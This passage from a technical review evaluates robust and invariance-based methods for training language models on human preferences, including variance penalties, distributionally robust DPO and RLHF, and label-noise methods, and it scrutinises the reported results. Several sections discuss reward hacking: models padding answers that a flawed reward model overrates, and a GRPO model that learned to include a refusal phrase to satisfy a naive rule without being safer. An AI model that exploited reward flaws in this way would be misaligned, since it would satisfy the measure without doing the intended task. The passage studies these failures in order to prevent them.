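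where $r_\psi$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model. With $\eta = 0.05$, the value in the experiments, an answer that is 90% likely to be in the high group has a coefficient of 0.045. An answer that is 20% likely to be in it has a coefficient of 0.01. Zheng and colleagues reason that a strong penalty on easy examples prevents reward hacking, while a weak one on hard examples leaves the policy room to find better answers.

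The probability never exceeds 1, so this rule can only weaken the fixed penalty, and the effect can be large. For example, if a reward model gives longer answers an undeserved bonus of 0.04 and the probability is the same for every answer to a given prompt, full optimization multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 2.2 when the coefficient is 0.05 and by about 55 when it is 0.01. This is a risk if some prompts are hard because they are unusual, since the reward model may be least accurate on those.

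*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty of any strength limits how much damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't correct the reward, and that some recent large-scale reinforcement learning omits the penalty altogether. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea of varying the penalty to DPO, setting its strength separately for each comparison.

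### Results on dialogue and summaries

Zheng and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters throughout. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned it on 52,000 conversations shared by users, then trained a reward model on Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. For summarization, they used 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, along with human comparisons of model-generated summaries.

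GPT-4 and human judges compared the method's answers with those of each baseline. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the group-invariant method, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Opponent | Judge | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL penalty | GPT-4 | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO without KL penalty | Humans | 65.8 / 8.4 | 38.0 / 9.5 | 44.2 / 30.8 |
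| PPO with KL penalty | GPT-4 | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| PPO with KL penalty | Humans | 38.7 / 25.8 | 28.5 / 10.8 | 37.1 / 20.2 |
| DPO | GPT-4 | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |
| DPO | Humans | 30.5 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 13.2 | 32.1 / 22.3 |

The fairest baselines are PPO with a KL penalty and DPO. PPO without the penalty was unstable on the Anthropic data and tended to produce meaningless text. The group-invariant method beat PPO with a KL penalty on all three tasks. It also beat DPO on helpful prompts and summaries, but GPT-4 judged the two about equal on harmful prompts, even though DPO uses no separate reward model, critic or inferred groups.

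The agreement between GPT-4 and the human judges is a strength of the study. Against PPO with a KL penalty and against DPO, the method's margin of wins over losses differed by at most about five points between the two kinds of judge. This agreement matters because GPT-4 had oddly narrow instructions to assess the potential harm of each response, even when comparing summaries of Reddit posts. The human judges used broader criteria, choosing the response that was more useful, more harmless and of higher quality, and they still favored the method.

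However, a win on a harmful prompt doesn't mean the answer was safe. In one published example, a user asks for the best time to rob a table of Girl Scout cookies. The group-invariant policy's response includes the tip that stealing may be easier late at night or in a less populated area, followed by a condemnation of the idea. The PPO and DPO responses include similar tips without the condemnation. The study also didn't measure how often the policy refused harmless requests, which matters because judging responses on harmfulness could favor a policy that refuses too much.

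Training was also more stable. On the Anthropic data, the method's return rose and then leveled off, while PPO's rose and then fell. But the paper labels this baseline "PPO," its usual name for the version without a KL penalty. Both versions of the group-invariant method in the graph had such a penalty, which could explain some or all of the difference. The adaptive penalty did earn more reward than the fixed one at the same distance from the starting model, which is useful if the reward model is right but harmful if it is wrong.

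### New sources of prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested the method out of distribution on harmful prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and on summarizing articles from CNN/DailyMail instead of Reddit posts. It still outperformed the baselines. Its win rates were mostly higher than on the in-distribution data, though they fell slightly against DPO and the original fine-tuned model on news articles. In one example, the group-invariant policy refused to give the easiest way to break into a house, while the PPO and DPO policies discussed picking locks and breaking windows.

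The paper highlights its summarization result, in which the method's loss rate against PPO fell from 32.2% on Reddit posts to 12.8% on news articles. But the PPO baseline had no KL penalty to keep it near its starting model, so it seems particularly likely to get worse on unfamiliar text. That would lower the method's loss rate even if the method did not improve. Measuring how much the method's own behavior changes would require absolute scores on both kinds of data, such as the share of harmful requests each policy refuses.

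The shifts were also fairly small. Both tests require the same kind of response as in training, and the policy still only writes text. The results support the claim that the method's advantage holds when the dataset changes, but they don't show whether safe behavior carries over from chat to tasks where a model acts through tools.

### What each part contributes

Removing one part of the method at a time, and varying the weight on the variance, gives a clearer picture of what helps. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against PPO with a fixed KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4:

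| Variance weight | KL penalty | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adaptive | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| 0.01 | Fixed | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| 0.01 | Adaptive | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| 0.05 | Adaptive | +10.0 | +18.5 | −1.9 |
| 0.1 | Adaptive | +11.4 | +19.6 | +1.1 |
| 1 | Adaptive | −9.5 | +10.4 | −9.6 |

The row with a fixed KL penalty is the cleanest test of the invariance penalty because it differs least from the baseline. The full method adds the adaptive penalty, which more than doubles the lead on harmful prompts and roughly doubles it on summaries, but this gain may not come from adapting the penalty to each example. If the two groups are equally large, the probability averages one half, so the average coefficient falls from 0.05 to about 0.025. A fixed coefficient of 0.025 might have done just as well, and Zheng and colleagues report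 only one coefficient for the PPO baseline.

The table also shows that the method needs a small weight. At a weight of 1, the policy lost to ordinary PPO on harmful prompts, with 27.4% wins and 36.9% losses. Zheng and colleagues write that the policy beats PPO at weights from 0.01 to 0.1, but at 0.05 it narrowly lost on summaries.

A short calculation shows why a large weight is harmful. Take two equally large groups with fixed membership, where the better group's return is $R_h$ and the other's is $R_l$. Their variance is $(R_h-R_l)^2/4$, so the policy maximizes

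$$\tfrac12 R_h + \tfrac12 R_l - \tfrac{\beta_{\text{policy}}}{4}(R_h-R_l)^2$$

The derivative of this objective is $\frac12 - \frac{\beta_{\text{policy}}}{2}(R_h-R_l)$ with respect to $R_h$ and $\frac12 + \frac{\beta_{\text{policy}}}{2}(R_h-R_l)$ with respect to $R_l$. The penalty therefore moves weight from the better group to the worse one, much as group DRO does. If the returns differ by 2, a penalty weight of 0.01 changes the derivatives from 0.50 each to 0.49 and 0.51. A penalty weight of 1 changes them to −0.5 and 1.5, so the objective improves when the policy does worse on the better group. This happens whenever the penalty weight exceeds 1 divided by the gap in returns.

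The paper's headline results use the best-performing weight, 0.01, which was the smallest positive weight in the table. Choosing the best of four settings on the same comparisons that are then reported tends to overstate the gain, particularly when the baseline gets no similar search. In the paper's favor, the headline results use two groups, even though the method had a much larger lead on harmful prompts with ten, winning 47.6% of comparisons and losing 16.2%. On summaries, however, its lead shrank from 16.4 points with two groups to 7.3 with ten. The three-group result on harmful prompts contains an error, since its wins, ties and losses add up to 89%.

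### Nearly identical objectives, very different results

Zheng and colleagues also put three other objectives into their framework, all using the groups inferred by their classifier. GPT-4 again compared each policy with PPO with a KL penalty:

| Objective | Harmful prompts: wins / losses | Helpful prompts: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.8 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
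| Group DRO | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |
| Macro average | 26.6 / 28.1 | 15.5 / 30.2 | 19.3 / 41.2 |

The variance penalty did best, but its advantage on harmful prompts was small. Its lead there was 14.5 points, compared with 12.0 for Just Train Twice (JTT), and it lost more comparisons than either JTT or group DRO.

The macro average's result is hard to explain from its printed objective, which is the ordinary expected return minus 0.01 times the average of the groups' returns. With two equally large groups, that is 99% of the ordinary return, so maximizing it should produce nearly the same policy as PPO. Yet the resulting policy lost to PPO with a KL penalty by 21.9 points on summaries and 14.7 on helpful prompts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which a macro average does nothing to discourage,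 but ordinary PPO doesn't discourage it either. If the minus sign is a misprint for a plus, the objective is 101% of the ordinary return and the result is just as hard to explain.

The version of JTT in this comparison is similarly close to PPO. It adds 0.01 times the worst group's return to the ordinary objective, so with two equal-sized groups, the worst group has a weight of 0.51 and the other has 0.50. Yet it beat PPO with a KL penalty on all three tasks.

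The experiments may have differed from the printed formulas, or other settings, such as the KL penalty, may have changed too. If neither happened, two almost identical training runs can differ by more than the method's main reported advantage. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

It also lacks a control with random groups. A policy trained with randomly assigned groups would go through the same procedure, but its groups would carry no information about difficulty or shortcuts. If that policy also beat PPO, its gain would have to come from something other than the inferred groups.

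The paper's significance test compares the results with a null hypothesis of one third wins, one third ties and one third losses, but two equally good methods can tie far more often than that. If 100 comparisons produced 20 wins, 60 ties and 20 losses, the test would give a $p$-value of about one in ten million, although neither method was ahead. The reported $p$-value of 0.014 against DPO is therefore not evidence that the method is better than DPO. The test also pools GPT-4's judgments with those of the human judges, who were evaluating the same methods.

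A better test would compare wins with losses, but the paper doesn't give the number of comparisons, which that test requires. On harmful prompts, the method led PPO with a KL penalty by 14.5 points. The 95% interval for that lead would be about −1 to 30 points with 100 prompts, and about 7 to 22 with 500. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

### Equal returns do not imply invariant features

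Even if repeated runs confirmed the gains, they wouldn't show that the policy had learned invariant features. Zheng and colleagues state their constraint as equal expected returns in every group. A policy can meet that constraint in several ways. Suppose its average return is 3 on easy prompts and 1 on hard ones:

| Change in behavior | Return on easy prompts | Return on hard prompts | Average | Variance |
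|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Better answers to hard prompts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Padded answers to hard prompts, which the reward model overrates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Worse answers to easy prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average return term rules out closing the gap between groups by making the easy answers worse, at least when the variance penalty is small. But better answers and padded answers score the same on both terms of the objective. If padding is easier to learn, the variance penalty adds to the incentive to pad, because padding also closes the gap.

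Equal returns are also the wrong target when the highest achievable return is lower for some prompts than for others. A polite refusal may never score as highly as a good answer to a factual question. Even the best possible policy would then have different returns on the two groups, and making them equal would mean lowering the return for at least one of them. Minimax regret would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing the best possible return, which is hard to know for an open-ended conversation.

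Another difficulty is that Zheng and colleagues' classifier separates high returns from low ones, so its split won't expose a shortcut that works on both easy and hard prompts. To support using two groups, Zheng and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who had also shown that existing group-invariant methods do not reliably prevent classifiers from relying on spurious correlations.

After training, the policy's reward scores on the training data roughly followed a bell curve, while PPO's had a long tail. Zheng and colleagues infer that their method doesn't overfit to outliers or shortcuts. The more even distribution is indirect evidence for this, but the scores come from the same reward model used to train the policy. A policy that slightly exploited the reward model on every prompt could also produce a bell curve. A direct test would add a known shortcut to the reward and measure whether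 the policy learned to use it.

### A later test of the variance penalty

No direct replication of the experiments seems to have been published by late 2026. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, applied invariance to the reward model instead of the policy, and the reward model's accuracy on transfer to another language rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. Panaganti and colleagues, who also infer groups while the policy trains, tested a second method for reasoning problems that varies the number of sampled answers by group while keeping the average fixed. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by a relative 9% to 11%, measured at each run's best checkpoint.

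Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the variance penalty in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to respond consistently to different versions of the same request. Some versions were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a program could grade. Others were open-ended, including harmful requests inside common jailbreak templates, and another language model scored most of the answers to these during training. The groups are known formats, so they don't have to be inferred.

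Wang and colleagues counted a request as correct only if the model handled every version correctly, which is a demanding standard. The percentages of correct requests were:

| Training method | Safety: familiar | Safety: new | Moral choices: familiar | Moral choices: new | Math: familiar | Math: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
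| GRPO with anchored penalty | 84.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

The new requests came from different models and different prompt-construction methods. The ordinary variance penalty, which was meant to make the model more consistent, made safety and moral choices worse on both familiar and new requests. The same happened when Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with a related algorithm, GSPO.

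They attribute this to the reversal calculated above. They prove that when one format has a lower loss than another and the penalty weight exceeds 1 divided by the gap between them, some change to the model improves the objective while making the better format worse. The proof assumes only that the better format's loss can still change and that the two formats' gradients don't lie along the same line. In practice, the model could become more consistent by getting the easily graded questions wrong. Math performance fell less, which fits this explanation because a program can grade most of the math versions and the formats differ less in reliability.

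This result shows that a variance penalty can fail badly even when the groups are meaningful and known in advance. It doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues, because they had also found that a large weight on the penalty is harmful, and Wang and colleagues don't state the weight they used.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, makes the penalty one-sided. It treats the program-graded versions as anchors and penalizes each open-ended version $c$ for its distance from them:

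$$\Omega(\theta) = \sum_{c \neq \text{anchor}} \big(R_c(\theta) - \mathrm{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)]\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) treats the anchor's loss as a constant, so training cannot reduce the penalty by making the anchor worse. The penalty pushes the model to improve open-ended answers that score below the anchor and discourages scores suspiciously far above it. This works only if the two kinds of score are on comparable scales.

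The anchored penalty raised consistency on new safety requests from 13.7% to 60.8%. With GSPO, the penalty raised it from 16.7% to 63.7%, but consistency on new math problems fell slightly, from 54.9% to 51.3%. Since open-ended answers usually score lower, much of the penalty's effect may come from giving those answers more weight in training. Wang and colleagues did not compare the penalty with simply increasing that weight.

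In another experiment, they replaced the language model that scored open-ended safety answers with a rule that gave full reward to any answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry." The model trained with plain GRPO learned to include the phrase, but its answers failed a stricter safety evaluation. The model trained with the anchored penalty also satisfied the rule but behaved much more safely under that evaluation. Both runs included the same correctly graded anchor questions. The penalty helped by using these questions to correct the flawed reward on open-ended prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' method, by contrast, every group's return comes from the same reward model.

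## Distributionally robust training on human preferences

A preference dataset can misrepresent deployment in three ways. Some groups of people may contribute too few comparisons, the prompts may differ from those that users send, or the labels may be unreliable. Distributionally robust versions of RLHF and DPO guard against one or more of these problems by training on the worst distribution near the data:

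| Problem | What the worst case can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups | Each group's share of the data | The comparisons within each group |
| Shifted prompts | The weight of each comparison, or the prompt's numerical representation | The labels |
| Unreliable labels | The probability that each label is right | The prompts and answers |

Papers often call all three "distribution shift," but a method that helps with one can make another worse.

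### A worst case within a set distance of the data

Let $P$ be the distribution of training comparisons and $\ell_\theta(z)$ the model's loss on comparison $z$. The general objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball of allowed distributions. A radius of zero gives ERM. Group DRO considers only mixtures of labeled groups. The ball requires no group labels, but it contains many more distributions, including some that no deployment would produce.

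If $D$ is the KL divergence, the worst distribution multiplies each comparison's weight by the exponential of its loss:

$$Q(z) = \frac{P(z)\,e^{\ell_\theta(z)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell_\theta/\tau}\big]}$$

The temperature $\tau$ depends on the radius, and a larger radius means a lower temperature. Suppose three comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and the temperature is 1:

| Loss | Exponential of the loss | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
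|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The weighted loss rises from 0.73 to 1.06. The new weights have a KL divergence of about 0.16 from equal weights, so 1.06 is the worst-case loss for a radius of 0.16. The temperature for a given radius $\rho$ is the $\tau$ that minimizes $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\tau}] + \tau\rho$, a standard result that *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) uses. In this example the two terms are 0.90 and 0.16, which add up to 1.06.

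The radius determines how large a shift the method covers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 90% of comparisons and the shorter answer is better in the other 10%. Covering a shift that raises the 10% to 50% requires a KL radius of about 0.51. A radius of 0.01 covers an increase to only about 14.5%.

Like the weights in group DRO, KL weights can't make up for examples that are missing from training. If all the comparisons come from chat, no radius will prepare the model for agentic tasks. A Wasserstein ball, which is defined by how far examples have to move, allows new examples, but in practice methods based on it usually make small changes to the numerical representation of existing examples.

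### Why a wrong label gains weight

Let $m$ be the model's reward for the answer labeled better minus its reward for the other answer. The usual preference loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Swapping the label changes $m$ to $-m$, which raises the loss by exactly $m$ when $m$ is positive.

If the model correctly favors an answer by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the wrong label multiplies the comparison's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If 5 of 100 comparisons have swapped labels and the model favors the truly better answer by 2 in all of them, the swapped comparisons get 28% of the weight. Their share grows as the model learns the real preference and its margin increases, reaching 74% at a margin of 4.

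A method designed for unreliable labels keeps the weights of the comparisons fixed and varies only the labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, derive the worst-case loss when up to a share $\epsilon$ of each label's probability can flip:

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \epsilon\max(m,0)$$

For $\epsilon$ below one half, this loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that means favoring the labeled answer by about 2.2, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The penalty limits confidence, but it doesn't help a group with too few comparisons, because every comparison keeps its original weight. It also leaves the loss unchanged when the model disagrees with a label, so it doesn't discount labels that look wrong.

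### Groups of people with different preferences

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main early method for labeled groups. The method applies the group DRO algorithm to the DPO loss and adds the group's name to each prompt, so the model can learn to answer differently for different groups.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that when every prompt names its group, applying the worst-case objective only to the step that maximizes reward changes nothing. The best policy already maximizes each group's reward separately, so there is no trade-off between groups to adjust. The objective has to be applied to the preference loss instead.

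They tested the method with Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer to each question was the one most people in that country had chosen, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The baseline was identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

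Averaged over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-performing country, and it narrowed the gap in loss between countries. Two countries were behind before preference training, and the algorithm gave them more weight. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 examples. India and China had only 376 and 309, so a shortage of data would not explain why Egypt and Japan started behind.

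The test covered the same five countries as training, which is the situation the method was built for. It also measured whether a model can predict survey answers, not whether it behaves as intended. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the method can lower average performance or the best group's performance, and that it has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) takes a different approach to diverse preferences. According to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), it fits a mixture of reward models with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's model. It then trains a policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards.

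How much the max-min objective lowers the average reward depends on whether the policy can tell the groups apart. Suppose 90% of users want short answers and 10% want long ones, and each user gets a reward of 1 for the preferred length and 0 for the other. A policy that can't tell the groups apart maximizes the average by always writing short answers, which gives the groups rewards of 1 and 0. The max-min policy writes short answers half the time, which gives both groups 0.5 and lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5. If the prompt identifies the user's group, both groups can get a reward of 1.

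### Shifted prompts and preferences

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect against changes in prompts. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the comparisons' weights. The worst case moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 16 with $\rho = 0.2$, the highest-loss comparison's weight rises from 6% to 26%, and the three with the lowest losses get none. The weights apply to whole comparisons, so a comparison can gain weight as easily from a wrong label as from an unusual prompt.

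Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, was:

| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
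| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At the best radius, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, safety hardly changed, and hard chat fell by 2.5 points. The reasoning category covers mathematics and programming, and in the one run that the paper breaks down further, most of the improvement came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. This is evidence that capability improved, but not that safe behavior generalized better.

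Large radii seriously harmed the reward models. In the length example, total variation has to reach 0.4 before the ball includes an equal mixture of the two kinds of comparison, and at that radius the reward models had already lost 11 points. A method with information about which comparisons contradicted the length shortcut could rebalance those alone, without also guarding against every other distribution at the same distance.

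Mandal and colleagues also trained policies and measured how often they assigned a higher probability to the better of two stored answers. Tests included HHH-Alignment, which covers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the chat benchmark MT-Bench. With a radius of 0.8, robust DPO scored 70.6% on HHH-Alignment against 69.2% for ordinary DPO, and 63.5% against 61.1% on MT-Bench. Accuracy on the training distribution rose even more, from 60.9% to 64.4%, so the gain was not specific to shifted data. Some of it may come from concentrating on harder comparisons.

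Robust PPO did best at a radius of 0.1, where it gained 1.2 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. Most other radii made little difference. The best radius was identified from the test results, so these gains reflect oracle selection. The distribution shift may also have been small, since the training data already included Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

Sahu and Wells apply the worst-case objective to online training, in which the current policy keeps writing new answers. They start from an algorithm called REBEL, which samples two answers $a^1$ and $a^2$ to a prompt $x$ and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in their rewards:

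$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1\mid x)}{\pi_t(a^1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2\mid x)}{\pi_t(a^2\mid x)}\right] \approx r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The robust versions minimize the worst-case squared error of this fit over a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball. For $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the parameters can shrink in proportion to $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary RLHF achieves the same rate in favorable conditions, while earlier analyses of robust DPO gave only $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, $d/n$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1. The proof assumes linear rewards, a simple class of policies and sufficiently varied data.

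Sahu and Wells report that their method outperformed both robust and ordinary baselines. The shifts they tested included new mixtures of the objectives that make up the reward, which are close to the preference shift they designed the method for. They also tested it on a dataset of comparisons of helpful and harmless answers that it wasn't trained on. The method still takes the reward difference as its target, so it can inherit the reward model's biases.

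### Unreliable labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that training should be robust only to uncertainty in the preference labels. In their view, collecting more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, but human disagreement and errors by AI judges persist. If the worst case could also change the prompts, training would become cautious about inputs that rarely occur. This argument holds only if the newly collected prompts come from the same source as deployment prompts.

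Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with an estimate $q$ of the probability that one answer is better, such as the share of annotators who chose it. The worst case can move this probability to

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

within the limits of 0 and 1, in whichever direction contradicts the model. With $\rho=0.1$, a probability of 0.5 can fall to 0.34, and one of 0.9 can fall to 0.81. A probability of 1 can't move at all. With a single yes-or-no label per comparison, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to DPO unless the developer first makes the labels less certain.

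Kim and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.8 billion parameters, and added noise by reversing the preference probabilities at a chosen rate. The table shows how often the model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. DrDPO is an earlier form of DPO designed to be robust to noisy data.

| Noise rate | Judge | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
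|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Reward model | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 30% | Reward model | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 60% | Reward model | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| 0% | GPT-4o mini | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| 30% | GPT-4o mini | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
| 60% | GPT-4o mini | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

With a reward model as the judge, DPO and DrDPO both beat DPO-PRO at 30% noise, although the paper states that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level. DPO-PRO led under both judges only at 60% noise, where it beat DPO by about two points.

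The 60% noise condition is a strange test of robustness because most labels mark the worse answer as better, so a model that learned them perfectly would learn the reverse of the intended preferences. A method can therefore score higher just by learning less from them. The comparison omits the model's score before preference training, which would have shown whether this happened.

The noise also suits the method because it makes the uncertainty visible in the label. A 30% noise rate turns a 90% preference into a 66% preference, whereas a single annotator's confident mistake produces a label with no sign of uncertainty.

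A second experiment used Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health program from instructions such as giving priority to young and low-income women. With clean labels, the model's functions won 55.0% of comparisons after DPO and 35.3% after DPO-PRO. With 30% label noise, they won 45.0% after DPO and 63.9% after DPO-PRO. It is hard to see why corrupting the labels would raise DPO-PRO's score by almost 29 points, so variation between runs may explain part of the result.

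In one published example, an instruction asked for priority for young and elderly women, but the DPO model also rewarded low income and low education. The DPO-PRO model still rewarded low education but not low income. Kim and colleagues attribute the unrequested features to spurious correlations in the noisy data, though a single example can't establish that DPO-PRO generally removes them.

### Robust weights within an answer

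Jin and colleagues apply worst-case training to parts of an answer. Their method, Distributionally Robust Token Optimization, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that rewards individual tokens. It splits each answer into up to eight spans, usually at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, and gives more weight to spans with a high PPO loss. At the start of an update, that loss is the negative of the *advantage*, which measures how much better a token did than expected. The weights therefore favor text that did worse than expected, either because it was wrong or because its reward was too low.

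The experiments used Llama 3 8B for mathematics and science and Qwen3-8B for programming. Accuracy was:

| Test | RTO | Best other ordinary method | Robust, chi-squared | Robust, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Same, with a step-by-step prompt | 74.4 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Same, in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
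| Graduate science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 60.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.8 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The paper highlights a 4.4-point gain over RTO on MATH-500. The gain over DPO, the strongest ordinary method on that test, is 2.3 points, or about 11 of the 500 problems. The chi-squared version beat every ordinary method on five of the eight tests, but each result comes from one training run.

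In a separate experiment with both training and testing on GSM8K, the robust versions were only slightly less accurate than RTO, scoring 79.8% and 80.1% compared with 80.2%. Training took about 17% longer. Adding the span weights to PPO without RTO's token rewards lowered accuracy on MATH-500. Jin and colleagues reported scores of 14.2% and 15.8%, compared with 17.0% for ordinary PPO.

Changing the language or form of the prompt is a real distribution shift, and the method was not designed around either change. But every test measures whether the model can solve a problem, not whether it stays honest or refuses a dangerous request in a new setting.

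### Testing each kind of protection on each kind of shift

To protect against all three problems, TPO reweights groups, makes small worst-case changes to each prompt's numerical representation, and adds the confidence penalty for unreliable labels. Jian and Yang also trained models with only one of these components, so their results show whether each one helps most with the problem it was designed for.

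They built preference data from short social media texts about emotions. A model continued the first few tokens of a text, and a scoring rule preferred continuations that expressed mainly fear, with a smaller weight on anger. The tests then changed one thing at a time:

- *Groups:* an algorithm had sorted the data into six groups, with shares between 3% and 40% in training. The test made them equal.
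- *Prompts:* a synonym replaced at most one word in each prompt.
- *Preferences:* the scoring rule now put most of its weight on anger.

Worst-group accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs, was:

| Test | DPO | Group component | Prompt component | Label component | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 77.8 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Groups | 76.2 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 81.7 |
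| Prompts | 77.0 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Preferences | 78.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| All three shifts | 76.4 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 79.9 |

The prompt component was the best single component on every test. When the group shares changed, it added 4.3 points to DPO's worst-group accuracy, while the component designed for that shift added 0.6. When the preferences changed, it added 4.9 points and the label component added 1.8. Its largest gain, 6.0 points, came with no shift. It therefore seems to act as a general regularizer here, so its success on shifted prompts is weak evidence that it protects against prompt shift in particular.

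The full TPO method raised average accuracy on the four shifted tests from DPO's 82.6% to 85.2%, and worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points. Without a shift, average accuracy was about the same, at 87.0% compared with 86.9% for DPO. Part of the gain doesn't require combining three components, since WDPO, an earlier method that uses one Wasserstein ball for all the preference data, came within 1.3 points of TPO's worst-group accuracy.

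Results varied with the base model. The worst-group gain over DPO was 4.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but less than half a point with a 1-billion-parameter one. DPO did worse with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than with the 0.5-billion-parameter one, which suggests that some of the baselines could have been tuned better.

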